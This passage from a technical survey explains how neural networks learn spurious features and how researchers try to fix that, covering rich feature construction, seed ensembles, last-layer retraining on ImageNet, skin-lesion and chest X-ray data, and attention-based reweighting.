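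Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on this task from random weights. With ordinary training (ERM), test accuracy averaged 66.6% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. The runs differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and image order. Evidently, networks that perform the same task on images from the training hospitals can differ greatly in accuracy on images from a new one.

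### Why training stops collecting features

Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, explain such differences with a definition. Let *C*(Φ) be the lowest average loss that a linear head can reach on a set of features Φ, for a given distribution of data. The set Φ₁ contains information that Φ₂ lacks if

*C*(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) < *C*(Φ₂)

In other words, adding Φ₁ to Φ₂ allows a better head. If two training runs both reach the lowest loss that any features allow, joining their features cannot lower the loss further. By this definition, the two sets of features contain the same information, even if they are completely different.

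The equivalence holds only for the training distribution. Suppose every tumour in the training hospitals had both enlarged cell nuclei and a darker stain. One run might learn the nuclei and another the stain, and each would predict every training label correctly. If the new hospital stained its slides differently, only the run that had learned the nuclei would still work. The training loss does not reward a network for learning both features. This problem is broader than gradient starvation because it applies even when the two features are equally easy to learn.

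Training may also discard redundant features that the network has already learned, and the usual penalty on squared weights seems to encourage this. Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then fitted a new head for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. When they transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 instead, the penalty lowered accuracy on the new task by only 3 points, perhaps because distinguishing a hundred classes already requires more features.

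### Building a richer representation in rounds

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022 forces each new network to learn something that the earlier ones did not. They call it rich feature construction:

1. Train a network with ERM, and sort the training images into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a second network from random weights to minimize the higher of the average losses on these two sets. Sort the images again by this network's mistakes.
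3. For further rounds, train another network to minimize the highest loss over all the sets so far.
4. Train a final network with a single feature extractor and several linear heads, where each head learns to reproduce the predictions of one earlier network. This is a form of distillation, which means training one network to copy others.
5. Discard these heads, freeze the extractor and fit a new head for the task.

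The second round needs both sets, as in Chen and colleagues' later method, FeAT, so that the new network cannot just reverse the first network's rule. If the new network reaches a lower worst-case loss than any head on the old features could, it must have learned new information. The fourth step then combines what was learned in all the rounds into one representation of ordinary size, whereas FeAT keeps training the same extractor.

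Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary and rich features using the same three methods for both: ERM, IRMv1 and vREx. The last of these trains the head to do equally well at every training hospital. They chose the settings using images from the training hospitals and kept the features frozen, except in the ordinary ERM network, which they trained as a whole. The table gives accuracy at the test hospital, with standard deviations over five runs.

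| Head | Ordinary features | Rich features, two rounds | Rich features, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% ± 9.8 | 78.2% ± 2.6 | 72.9% ± 5.3 |
| IRMv1 | 69.6% ± 10.5 | 78.0% ± 2.1 | 72.7% ± 5.5 |
| vREx | 69.6% ± 10.5 | 77.9% ± 2.7 | 72.7% ± 5.4 |

Two rounds raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points, and the choice of head made almost no difference with the richer features. The averages are uncertain because the ordinary networks varied so much between runs. With vREx, the gain is only about 1.7 times its standard error. The smaller spread between runs may be the more useful result for a hospital, which would deploy one network rather than an average of five.

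The second network alone scored 73.2%, so the combined representation outperformed both networks it was built from. A third round made the result worse, so the procedure depends on stopping at the right time. The third network scored only 61.8% on its own, and the final network had to fit those weaker features into a vector of the same length.

The method does not assume that a particular round will find the core feature. Some other methods assume that the core feature is the second easiest to learn. This is true of Colored MNIST, where colour is easier to learn than shape, and one such method scored 70.9% there. When Zhang and colleagues changed the noise so that shape predicted the label better than colour did, its score fell to 51.0%, while vREx on rich features reached 84.0%.

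As with FeAT, better features alone were not enough on the original Colored MNIST. With the features frozen, an ERM head scored 35.6% and a vREx head 69.9%, compared with 72.1% for a network trained without colour. The weakness on the coloured digits was therefore in the head, whereas on the tumour slides it was in the features.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Rich feature construction deliberately makes the networks different. Zhang and Bottou used a simpler method. They trained several networks in the same way but with different seeds, then concatenated their representations. If one run had already learned everything useful, adding the others' representations would not help.

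They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and fitted linear heads for three other image collections, including iNaturalist, which has photographs of thousands of plant and animal species. To check whether size alone mattered, they also trained wider versions of ResNet-50 and a single network made of four ResNet-50s side by side.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
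| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One network, twice as wide | 94 million | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

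On ImageNet, the ten joined networks and the widest single network scored nearly the same, 78.36% and 78.46%. On iNaturalist, the joined networks led by 11 points despite having fewer parameters. At an equal size of 94 million parameters, four separate networks beat the single network of twice the width by 0.6 points on ImageNet and by 9 on iNaturalist.

The two networks made of four ResNet-50s are the closest comparison, because they have the same design and an equally long representation. The network whose parts were trained separately scored almost 5 points higher on iNaturalist. When all four parts were trained together, one learned to do the task and the other three then learned very little. A linear head on that part alone classified 74% of the ImageNet training images correctly, while heads on the other three classified 9%, 1% and 0.4% correctly.

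Zhang and Bottou conclude that training also finds diverse features and then abandons them within a single run. They trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of 100 bird species at a high learning rate and saved five copies along the way. They then tested these copies on new species, with five species to choose from and one labelled example of each. The best copy scored 59.7%, and joining the feature vectors of all five gave 72.6%. Distilling the five into one ResNet-18 gave 68.4%, so the longer vector was not the main reason for the gain. Some of the improvement may come from averaging out noise, which matters a great deal when each class has only one example.

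Joining networks also helped on the tumour slides, though less than rich feature construction did. With vREx heads, two joined networks scored 74.3%, and twenty scored 76.4% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Distilling the twenty into one network gave 73.3%. Training with different random seeds therefore recovers much of what an ordinary network lacks, but two rounds of deliberate search for new features found more than twenty seeds did.

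### What a new head cannot add

Zhang and colleagues presented the tumour results as a reply to Rosenfeld and colleagues' suggestion that ERM's features may already be good enough. But Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted their "cheating" heads with labels from the test domain, whereas the heads in the tumour experiment were fitted only on data from the training hospitals. A head fitted on slides from the test hospital might have recovered much of the missing accuracy from ordinary features. The tumour results show that it is hard to find a good head for ordinary features without such slides, but not that those features lack the necessary information.

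The iNaturalist results are stronger evidence against the claim that one run is enough. These heads, like the "cheating" heads, had the advantage of labelled images from the new task, yet a head on one ResNet-50 still scored 12 points lower than a head on ten. The missing features could be learned from ImageNet with the same design and settings, but a single run did not learn them.

This is consistent with the success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, where representing the bird helps a network fit the training images with mismatched backgrounds. ImageNet training gives no comparable incentive to learn the details that separate two similar species if both belong to the same ImageNet class, or if another feature already identifies them. A single training run may therefore learn the features its task needs but miss those that only become necessary later.

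Pretraining on more varied images might close part of this gap, since more features would then be useful during training. Zhang and Bottou tested networks pretrained without labels on a billion Instagram images. On iNaturalist, three joined networks with 1.06 billion parameters in total scored 47.2%, and a single network with 1.27 billion scored 46.9%. On CIFAR-100, the joined networks still scored about 2 points higher. These networks differed in size as well as seed, so the comparison is less controlled than the one with ResNet-50s.

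### Measuring how diverse the features are

The gain from joining two networks is a measure of their diversity. Under the definition above, it is *C*(Φ₂) − *C*(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂), the amount by which the best head improves when it can also use the other network's features. Joining two ResNet-50s raised accuracy by 2.0 points on ImageNet and 5.4 on iNaturalist, so the same pair looks fairly similar on one task and quite different on another. Networks that have learned different features can still show zero gain on the training data, and a positive gain can come from either core or spurious features. With limited data, part of the gain may also come from averaging out noise.

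Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, instead compared features between runs directly. They trained 20 ResNet-18s on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and took the 50 directions from each network in which its representations varied most. They counted two directions from different networks as the same feature if their values were strongly correlated over the test images. The 1,000 directions formed 680 groups, so the networks shared some features but far from all.

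A few of these features appeared in many images, and most appeared in few. The more images contained a feature, the more networks had learned it. This suggests that a single network is most likely to miss the rare ones. Networks that shared many features also tended to make the same mistakes.

The method's results depend on its thresholds. Jiang and colleagues counted the most strongly correlated tenth of the pairs as matches, so the number of matches would be similar even if the networks had much less in common. Two networks could also contain the same information but spread it differently over their directions, and the method would count it as several different features. A core feature with little variation might not be among the 50 directions. The networks also trained on different subsets of the data, so not all of the differences come from the seed.

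Effective rank needs only one network. It measures how evenly a matrix, such as a layer's weights or the representations of many images, spreads over the available directions. The singular values *σᵢ* give the strength of each direction. If *pᵢ* is *σᵢ* divided by the sum of all the singular values, one common definition is

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total strength and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, even though a linear head could use all four. Whitening raises the effective rank of a representation to its maximum without adding any information.

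A high effective rank can show that a network uses many directions, but those directions may be unrelated to features that would be useful on new data. Yunis trained three kinds of network on true labels and on random ones, which a network can fit only by memorizing examples. The middle layers' weights had a higher effective rank with random labels.

### Ensembles that spread the risk

So far, the explanation for the gains has been that other networks supply missing features. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, can also improve by relying on a larger number of spurious features.

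In their example, networks must tell dogs, cows and camels apart. In the training data, cows always stand on grass and camels always have brown fur. One network uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and its fur. For a brown dog on grass, the first network gives scores of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. The second gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but the average is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the ensemble correctly predicts "dog". This works because the shape raises the dog score in both networks, while the grass raises the cow score in only one and the brown fur raises the camel score in only the other.

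Averaging two networks with different spurious features can greatly improve accuracy on unfamiliar data, even if the second network adds no new core feature. Suppose that each network uses two core and three spurious features, and each feature casts one vote for one of three classes. At test time, each spurious feature keeps its usual link to the label 10% of the time and otherwise votes at random. If ties are broken at random, one network is right 86.5% of the time, and averaging the two raises this to 97.3%. The result is the same whether the networks use the same two core features or different ones.

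Lin and colleagues tested this on images of digits with 32 coloured patches. In training, every patch's colour matched the digit. In the test images, each patch had an 80% chance of getting a random colour instead. For comparison, they made a version in which all the patches had the same colour, so there was only one spurious feature.

| Networks averaged | Accuracy, 32 separate patches | Accuracy, one shared colour |
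|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 27.8% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 27.8% |

Averaging sixteen networks gained almost 16 points over a single network when there were 32 spurious features. It did not help when there was only one spurious feature, because all the networks relied on the same colour.

The second column also suggests that these networks ignored the digit. A patch has the right colour 28% of the time (20% because it keeps that colour and 8% by chance), which almost exactly matches the measured accuracy. The networks in the first column probably relied on colour too. By a rough calculation, a majority vote over all 32 patches would be right about 90% of the time without using the digit, so the gain from averaging is not evidence that any of the networks had learned the core feature.

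This makes the results on the tumour slides harder to interpret. A head on twenty joined networks may do better at a new hospital because it spreads its weight over many hospital-specific features, rather than because some of the networks learned a feature that works at every hospital. Fitting heads on labelled slides from the test hospital, with ordinary and joined features, would help separate these explanations. If ordinary features then did as well as joined ones, the original problem would have been in the head rather than in the features.

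The same idea may explain why averaging a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning helps. On five test sets that differ from ImageNet in style or content, the original CLIP averaged 58.1% accuracy and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet averaged 53.8%. A network with the average of their weights reached 63.0% and correctly classified some images that both of the others got wrong. Lin and colleagues found that the fine-tuned network was often too confident, which gave its mistakes too much influence. Fine-tuning with two methods that reduce confidence raised the averaged network's accuracy to 64.9%.

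### Keeping features through fine-tuning

A rich representation can become poorer during fine-tuning. When Zhang and Bottou joined ten ResNet-50s and fine-tuned them together on iNaturalist, accuracy was 64.4%, hardly better than the 64.2% of a single one. Fine-tuning each network separately, joining the results and then fitting a head gave 69.1%. A single network four times as wide reached 67.0%. Fine-tuning the networks together apparently removed most of the benefit of having ten.

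Running ten networks takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Fine-tuning with Very Large Dropout*, found a way to keep more features in one network. They used dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers in a network to zero at each training step, at a rate of about 90%. If the network relied on a single number in its representation, that number would be available only 10% of the time. With ten numbers that could each serve the same purpose, at least one would remain 65% of the time, and with thirty, 96%. Redundant features therefore lower the training loss, which they don't do in ordinary training.

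Dropout this heavy works only in fine-tuning, because a large network is nearly impossible to train from random weights with so much of its representation missing. On unfamiliar data, a single network fine-tuned this way did better than both ensembles and weight averaging. The result supports the view that pretraining supplies many useful features and that ordinary fine-tuning uses too few of them. But dropout preserves redundant spurious features as well as core ones, so some of the gain may come from relying on many spurious features instead of a few, as in Lin and colleagues' ensembles.

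It has proved harder to improve on random seeds by making networks differ on purpose. Yunis confirmed in 2026 that joined networks with different seeds beat a single larger network on new image tasks. Networks trained to differ in which images they represent as similar did substantially better still. But in language modelling, no version of this method beat an ordinary ensemble on unfamiliar text. It also did not help to penalize networks for making similar predictions, to give more weight to words that earlier networks predicted badly, or to weight words by how uncertain those networks were.

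## Object textures and skin lesions: what a new final layer leaves behind

A network may represent the core feature in a form that a new final layer can't use cleanly. There was little sign of this problem on Waterbirds, where retraining the final layer closed most of the gap between the groups. In networks trained on ordinary photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays, retraining the final layer was only a partial fix.

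### Backgrounds in ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used ImageNet-9, a subset sorted into nine broad classes, with 45,000 training and 4,050 validation images. One altered version of the dataset shows each object on a black background, and another places it on the background of a randomly chosen image.

The final layer trained on ImageNet predicts the wrong classes for this task, so the baseline was a new final layer fitted to the unaltered images. It correctly classified 92% of the objects on black backgrounds and 86% of those on mixed backgrounds. The representation therefore contained enough information to recognize most objects, though unrelated backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

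Heads fitted to mixed images did better on objects with mixed backgrounds, on objects alone and on objects pasted onto paintings, which no head had trained on. Their accuracy on the original photographs fell slightly, since real backgrounds carry information about the class. When the researchers gave each test object seven other backgrounds, the baseline kept its original prediction 87.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a head fitted to mixed images.

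Another measure, the share of mixed images for which the prediction matched the background's class and not the object's, fell only from 14.8% to 11.2%, but it may understate the repair. The 14.8% is hard to reconcile with the baseline's 86% accuracy, which allows only about 14% errors of any kind. The count may include images whose random background came from the object's own class. If so, with nine equally common classes, those would be 11.1% of the images, and the new head would have almost no background-driven errors left.

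### Texture and shape

The second ImageNet experiment uses a test from 2018 in which each image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as an airplane covered in clocks. Shape bias is the share of images that a network classifies by shape. People mostly classify by shape, but an ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape bias of only 21.4%.

To change this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new final layer on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet repainted so that texture no longer indicates the class. They compared the result with networks trained entirely on the same images. The last two columns give accuracy on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and on photographs damaged by effects such as noise and blur.

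| Training images | Part trained | Shape bias | ImageNet | Renditions | Damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | whole network | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Stylized | head only | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Stylized | whole network | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Both | head only | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Both | whole network | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

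When trained on stylized images alone, the new head made up about a fifth of the difference in shape bias and lost 11 points of ordinary accuracy. It was fitted to 1.2 million images, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the shortfall. Training the whole network evidently produced features that a new head could not get from the old ones.

When the training images included both renditions and damaged photographs, training only a new head did nearly as well on renditions as training the whole network. On damaged photographs, the new head gained less than 1 point, compared with 6 for the whole network. So even for a single network, how much of the failure is due to the head can depend on how the test images differ from the training images.

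Kirichenko and colleagues point to another network, trained on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ones, as evidence that shape bias depends heavily on the head. Its shape bias was only 20.5%, but it was more accurate than the original network on all three test sets, and earlier work had found that it transferred better to outlining objects. They infer that it had good shape features but gave them little weight. However, the last round of training changed every layer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the head.

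In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute what the test measures. They point out that the "texture" in these images also contains colour and pieces of outline, and that it covers the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up small parts of objects, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people.

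Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape. The gap between 34.0% and 81.4% shows that training only a new final layer cannot reproduce the effect of training every layer, but it may not measure how much shape information the old features lack. A better, more modern training recipe also helped, without any stylized images. A ResNet-50 trained this way kept 62% of its accuracy on the 6-by-6 grid.

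Some ImageNet shortcuts are easier to remove. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) searches the representation for components that respond to things that often accompany an object. It confirms them with web photographs that contain only the accompanying thing but that four ImageNet models still assign to the object's class. Its correction, SpuFix, reduces this dependence with a negligible effect on test accuracy.

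### Skin lesions with coloured patches

In medical data, the rare group may not exist. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. The task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Coloured patches attached to the patient's skin appear in 46% of the 14,445 benign training images and in none of the 1,914 malignant ones.

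Since there were no malignant lesions with patches, Le and colleagues made some by adding patches to 60 validation and 479 test images of malignant lesions. This gave them a balanced set of 240 validation images, 60 from each group, which they used to fit a new final layer on a fine-tuned ResNet-50.

| Group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
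| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| All test images | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues use "worst group" for the group that had the lowest accuracy before retraining, and accuracy on that group rose by 21 points. But accuracy on benign lesions without patches fell by almost 17 points, which made them the new worst group. Worst-group accuracy as usually defined, the lowest accuracy on any group, therefore rose from 64.4% to 77.7%.

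Much of this change looks like a shift in the threshold between the classes. On images without patches, accuracy averaged over the two classes rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Only 12% of the training lesions were malignant, compared with half of the balanced set. Adding the same constant to every image's malignancy score would also correct some errors on malignant lesions while causing more on benign ones, without changing the weight of any feature. A clinic may welcome that trade, since a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, but shifting the threshold is different from removing a shortcut.

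The original head was about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without an added patch. After retraining, accuracy was higher with a patch in both classes, by 13 points for malignant lesions and 18 for benign ones. This is strange because a head that did not use patches should not show this pattern, and a head that treated every patch as a sign of the same class would do better on one class and worse on the other.

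One possible explanation is that the new head distinguishes added patches from real ones. In the balanced set, every added patch was on a malignant lesion and every real patch was on a benign one, so any visible difference between them would be a perfect shortcut. Another is that benign lesions with patches are easier to classify, as they were for the original head. Adding patches to benign lesions in the same way would help separate these explanations.

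### Neurons that respond to both lesion and patch

Le and colleagues also examined the network's neurons, which here are the 2,048 numbers in its representation. The l1 penalty set 96% of the new head's weights to zero, which left about 80 neurons in use. On Waterbirds, it set 65% to zero.

Activation maps show where in an image a neuron responds. Some of the neurons that the new head had dropped responded to the patch or to the edges of the image but very little to the lesion. Some of the neurons to which it gave large weights responded only to the lesion, even when a patch was present.

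Other neurons that the head kept responded to the centre of the lesion when the picture contained only a lesion, but to the patch when there was also a patch. Maps for the whole prediction were also mixed. In some images the new head gave more weight to the lesion than the old head had, but the patch still contributed.

Le and colleagues caution that researchers still debate how well such methods explain a network, and that the maps themselves may be inaccurate. They counted a neuron as responding to the core feature if it responded to the part of the image containing the lesion. This does not show that the neuron measures what dermatologists look for, such as asymmetry or an irregular border. The maps come from selected examples, so they show that mixed neurons probably exist but not how common they are or how many errors they cause.

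### Chest X-rays

Retraining the final layer made even less difference on the chest X-rays that Izmailov and colleagues tested, where a model can use a chest drain as a cue for a collapsed lung. It raised the score for the harder group from 68.8 to 71.6 after ordinary training, and from 71.3 to 72.5 after training that gave the two classes equal weight.

This score is the probability, in percent, that the network ranks a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without. Izmailov and colleagues calculated it separately for collapsed lungs with and without a drain and reported the lower result. When the lower result comes from the group without a drain, none of the X-rays being compared show a drain. Reducing the weight on a feature that responds only to drains would then leave the ranking unchanged, and a new final layer could help only by making better use of signs in the lung.

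The aim also differs from that on Waterbirds. The researchers wanted a model that could recognize a collapsed lung without a drain as well as with one. They had no known examples of drains in healthy patients, so using the drain as a cue did not cause errors in any group they could test. The small gain could mean that the lung features were weak, or that the validation set had too few examples to find better weights. That set contained 204 X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain, 300 of collapsed lungs with one, and 10,714 without a collapsed lung.

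The chest drain remains a common test case. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses 1,152 X-rays in which a drain appears in every image of a collapsed lung and in no others. An AI agent examines the network's features and picks out those that represent something other than evidence of the disease, without being told in advance what the shortcut is.

### Why a linear head can't always separate two features

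A neuron that mixes two features is not necessarily a problem, because a head can combine several neurons. Let *c* be the evidence from the lesion and *s* the evidence from the patch, and suppose that two neurons compute

*h₁* = *c* + *s*

*h₂* = *c* + *s*/2

Neither *h₁* nor *h₂* isolates the core feature *c*, but 2*h₂* − *h₁* = *c*, so the head can recover it with a linear combination of the two. This fails if every neuron mixes the features in the same proportion, as in Chen and colleagues' simplest model.

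Even when separation is possible, it can amplify noise. If each neuron has independent noise of variance *v*, the combination 2*h₂* − *h₁* has noise of variance 5*v*. The more similar the two mixtures are, the more separating them amplifies the noise, and the more data a head needs to find the right weights. This may be why a few hundred balanced images are sometimes not enough.

The mixed neurons in the skin network would be worse, because their response is not a sum of the two signals. If a neuron measures the lesion when there is no patch and the patch when there is one, it carries no information about the lesion in images with patches, and no weight on that neuron can restore that information. The head must rely on other neurons, if any measure the lesion reliably.

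Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace much of the mixing in convolutional networks to one step just before the head. The last convolutional layer computes each feature at many positions in the image. Let *Aⱼ(p)* be the value of feature *j* at position *p*. The network then averages over all *P* positions:

*hⱼ* = (1/*P*) Σₚ *Aⱼ(p)*

A bird and its background occupy different positions, so they may be easy to separate before the features are averaged over positions but not afterward. Suppose there are 49 positions, the bird covers 10 of them, and a feature is 1 wherever there is a waterbird or water and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 10/49 ≈ 0.20 for a waterbird on land and 39/49 ≈ 0.80 for a landbird on water. A head that has only this average cannot rank these two birds correctly without ranking birds on plain backgrounds incorrectly. Averaging over only the bird's positions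 would give 1 for the waterbird and 0 for the landbird.

### Separating directions with a linear autoencoder

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried to separate bird from background in the features a pretrained ResNet-50 produces after average pooling. They used Waterbirds, which the network had not been trained on. They scored each neuron by how much more it depended on the bird's pixels than on the background's. Keeping only the highest-scoring neurons helped somewhat.

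They then trained a linear autoencoder, which re-expresses the representation *z* in new coordinates from which a second linear map can reconstruct it. The new coordinates have three parts: *z_y* for the bird, *z_c* for the background and *z_n* for everything else. Training minimizes

loss for predicting the bird from *z_y* + loss for predicting the background from *z_c* + 10 × reconstruction error + 50 × dependence between *z_y* and *z_c*

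The last term measures the statistical dependence between the two parts. Bird and background are correlated in the original training set, so penalizing dependence there could remove useful information about the bird. Darbinyan and colleagues avoided this by sampling the rare groups more often until all four groups were equally represented, which requires group labels.

Finally, they fitted ordinary heads to the original, biased training images, except in the last row of the table.

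| What the head receives | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 60.2% | 83.1% |
| 100 neurons that depend most on the bird | 67.7% | 88.0% |
| Bird part of the autoencoder | 78.7% | 91.2% |
| 20 main directions of the bird part | 81.7% | 93.9% |
| Full representation, balanced backgrounds | 82.9% | 92.3% |

Keeping the 20 directions in which the bird part varied most brought the result close to that of a head fitted to balanced data. Doing the same with the original representation lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3%, because its main directions usually included the background.

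The autoencoder is linear, like the whitening of Holstege and colleagues, so it changes which head the fitting procedure finds but does not make any new classifier possible. The experiment therefore shows that a linear head could already largely separate bird from background without it.

Darbinyan and colleagues call the 82.9% in the last row an upper bound, but it applies only to heads fitted their way, without a penalty on the weights. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% with DFR on the same kind of network. DFR's weight penalty probably accounts for part of the difference.

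Randomly rotating the representation preserves all its information but mixes the neurons together. Selecting the best coordinates worked much less well after the rotation, so some neurons in this ResNet-50 were already fairly specific to the bird or the background. That may help explain why the l1 penalty suits DFR, since the penalty removes individual neurons rather than directions. The researchers found no such specific neurons in DINOv2, but the autoencoder still improved worst-group accuracy.

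Researchers have since looked for finer directions inside CLIP. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes an autoencoder with 49,152 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Switching off features linked to the shortcut worked better on Waterbirds and CelebA than switching off CLIP's own neurons. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes a method that starts from CLIP's weights instead. A language model rated descriptions of 4,096 directions in the last four layers by how strongly they related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers deleted the directions that scored 3 or more out of 5. Both methods change the network below the head, so they can have effects that no new head could reproduce.

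### Replacing the average with attention

Chew and Wang's remedy acts before the features are averaged. Deep attention reweighting gives each position its own weight:

*hⱼ* = Σₚ *aⱼ(p)* *Aⱼ(p)*

A small attention module calculates the weights *aⱼ(p)* by comparing the features at each position with learned patterns, so the weights can follow the bird wherever it is in the image. Chew and Wang train this module and the head on 1,000 balanced images and keep the rest of the network frozen.

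The predictions' dependence on the core feature was measured on a ten-class version of Dominoes, in which each image shows a digit above a photograph. The photograph is the core feature. It was replaced with one from another image, and the change in the network's output was recorded. The same was then done with the digit. The core effect is the photograph's share of the two changes combined, averaged over the images. A value of 100% would mean that the digit has no influence.

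The core effect was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after DFR, so the new head still depended substantially on the digit. Attention raised the core effect to 95.2%, almost the same as the 95.6% of a network trained without the correlation. The extra trainable weights do not seem to explain this gain, because retraining the last convolutional layer along with the head involves more weights and gave a core effect of only 85.7%.

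The same measurement supports their explanation of the mixing. Most feature maps depended on both halves of the image overall, but at individual positions they often depended almost entirely on one half.

Chew and Wang compared accuracy on six datasets, using ResNet-18s trained from random weights. The table gives average accuracy on the groups where the shortcut fails, so the figures are not comparable with worst-group accuracies. For methods that do not retrain on the 1,000 balanced images, they added those images to the training data.

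| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious (dog breeds) | 89.2% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| SpuCo Animals | 39.8% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

Attention beat DFR on every dataset, by 1 to 4 points, but Group DRO still beat both methods on Waterbirds. On Dominoes, attention removed nearly all of the excess dependence on the digit, but accuracy rose by only 3.4 points. Most of the remaining errors probably came from weak features of the photographs, which neither method can improve.

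Attention also needs the two features to be in different parts of the image. On coloured digits, where shape and colour share the same pixels, it did no better than DFR. Skin patches lie beside the lesion, which should suit the method, but Chew and Wang did not test it on medical images.

### Changing the layers below the head

A shortcut can appear in layers well before the last one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites work by Boland and colleagues, who attached linear probes to the middle layers of networks trained on artificially biased data and found that different shortcuts emerge at different depths.

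In a follow-up to the skin study, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, removed connections throughout the network. Their method, PruSC, needs no group labels:

1. Sort the representations of the training images into eight clusters. On CelebA, these clusters matched gender slightly better than hair colour, although the network had trained to predict hair colour.
2. Choose a smaller training set with equal numbers from each class, including the images that lie in clusters dominated by another class.
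3. Freeze the weights and learn which half of them to keep. The loss draws together images of the same class from different clusters, and pushes apart images in the same cluster.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on the smaller set.

On the skin lesions, PruSC reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.1%, close to DFR's 77.7% and well above group DRO's 59.0%. Unlike PruSC, both of those methods trained on malignant lesions with added patches. When Le and colleagues used PruSC's smaller training set to fit only a new head, worst-group accuracy was 48.8%, so changing the inner layers gave a result 26 points higher than changing the head with the same images. The advantage did not hold on Waterbirds, where PruSC scored 82.5% and DFR scored 91.5%.

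Another approach is to separate the features from the start. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared methods that train the whole network to put the disease and the spurious feature in separate parts of the representation and penalize any dependence between the parts. These methods resemble the linear autoencoder, except that the penalty affects every layer. One of their tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs in about 100,000 chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the spurious feature.

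These methods improved classification when the spurious correlation was strong. They worked best when combined with more frequent sampling of the rare groups. The combination outperformed sampling alone and took about as much computation. Like DFR, this approach works only for a spurious feature that someone has already identified and labelled.

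## Language models: shortcuts in text

Researchers build text classifiers much as they build image classifiers, with a pretrained language model as the feature extractor. Google released BERT in 2018 after training it to fill in missing words in books and English Wikipedia. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two datasets with known shortcuts and then applied DFR.

Each example in MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, labeled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "no" or "never" in the second sentence. Of the training pairs with such a word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs. But a negation word doesn't always mean a contradiction. For example, "the lawyer did not know" implies "the lawyer had no idea". Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs combine a negation word with an implication.

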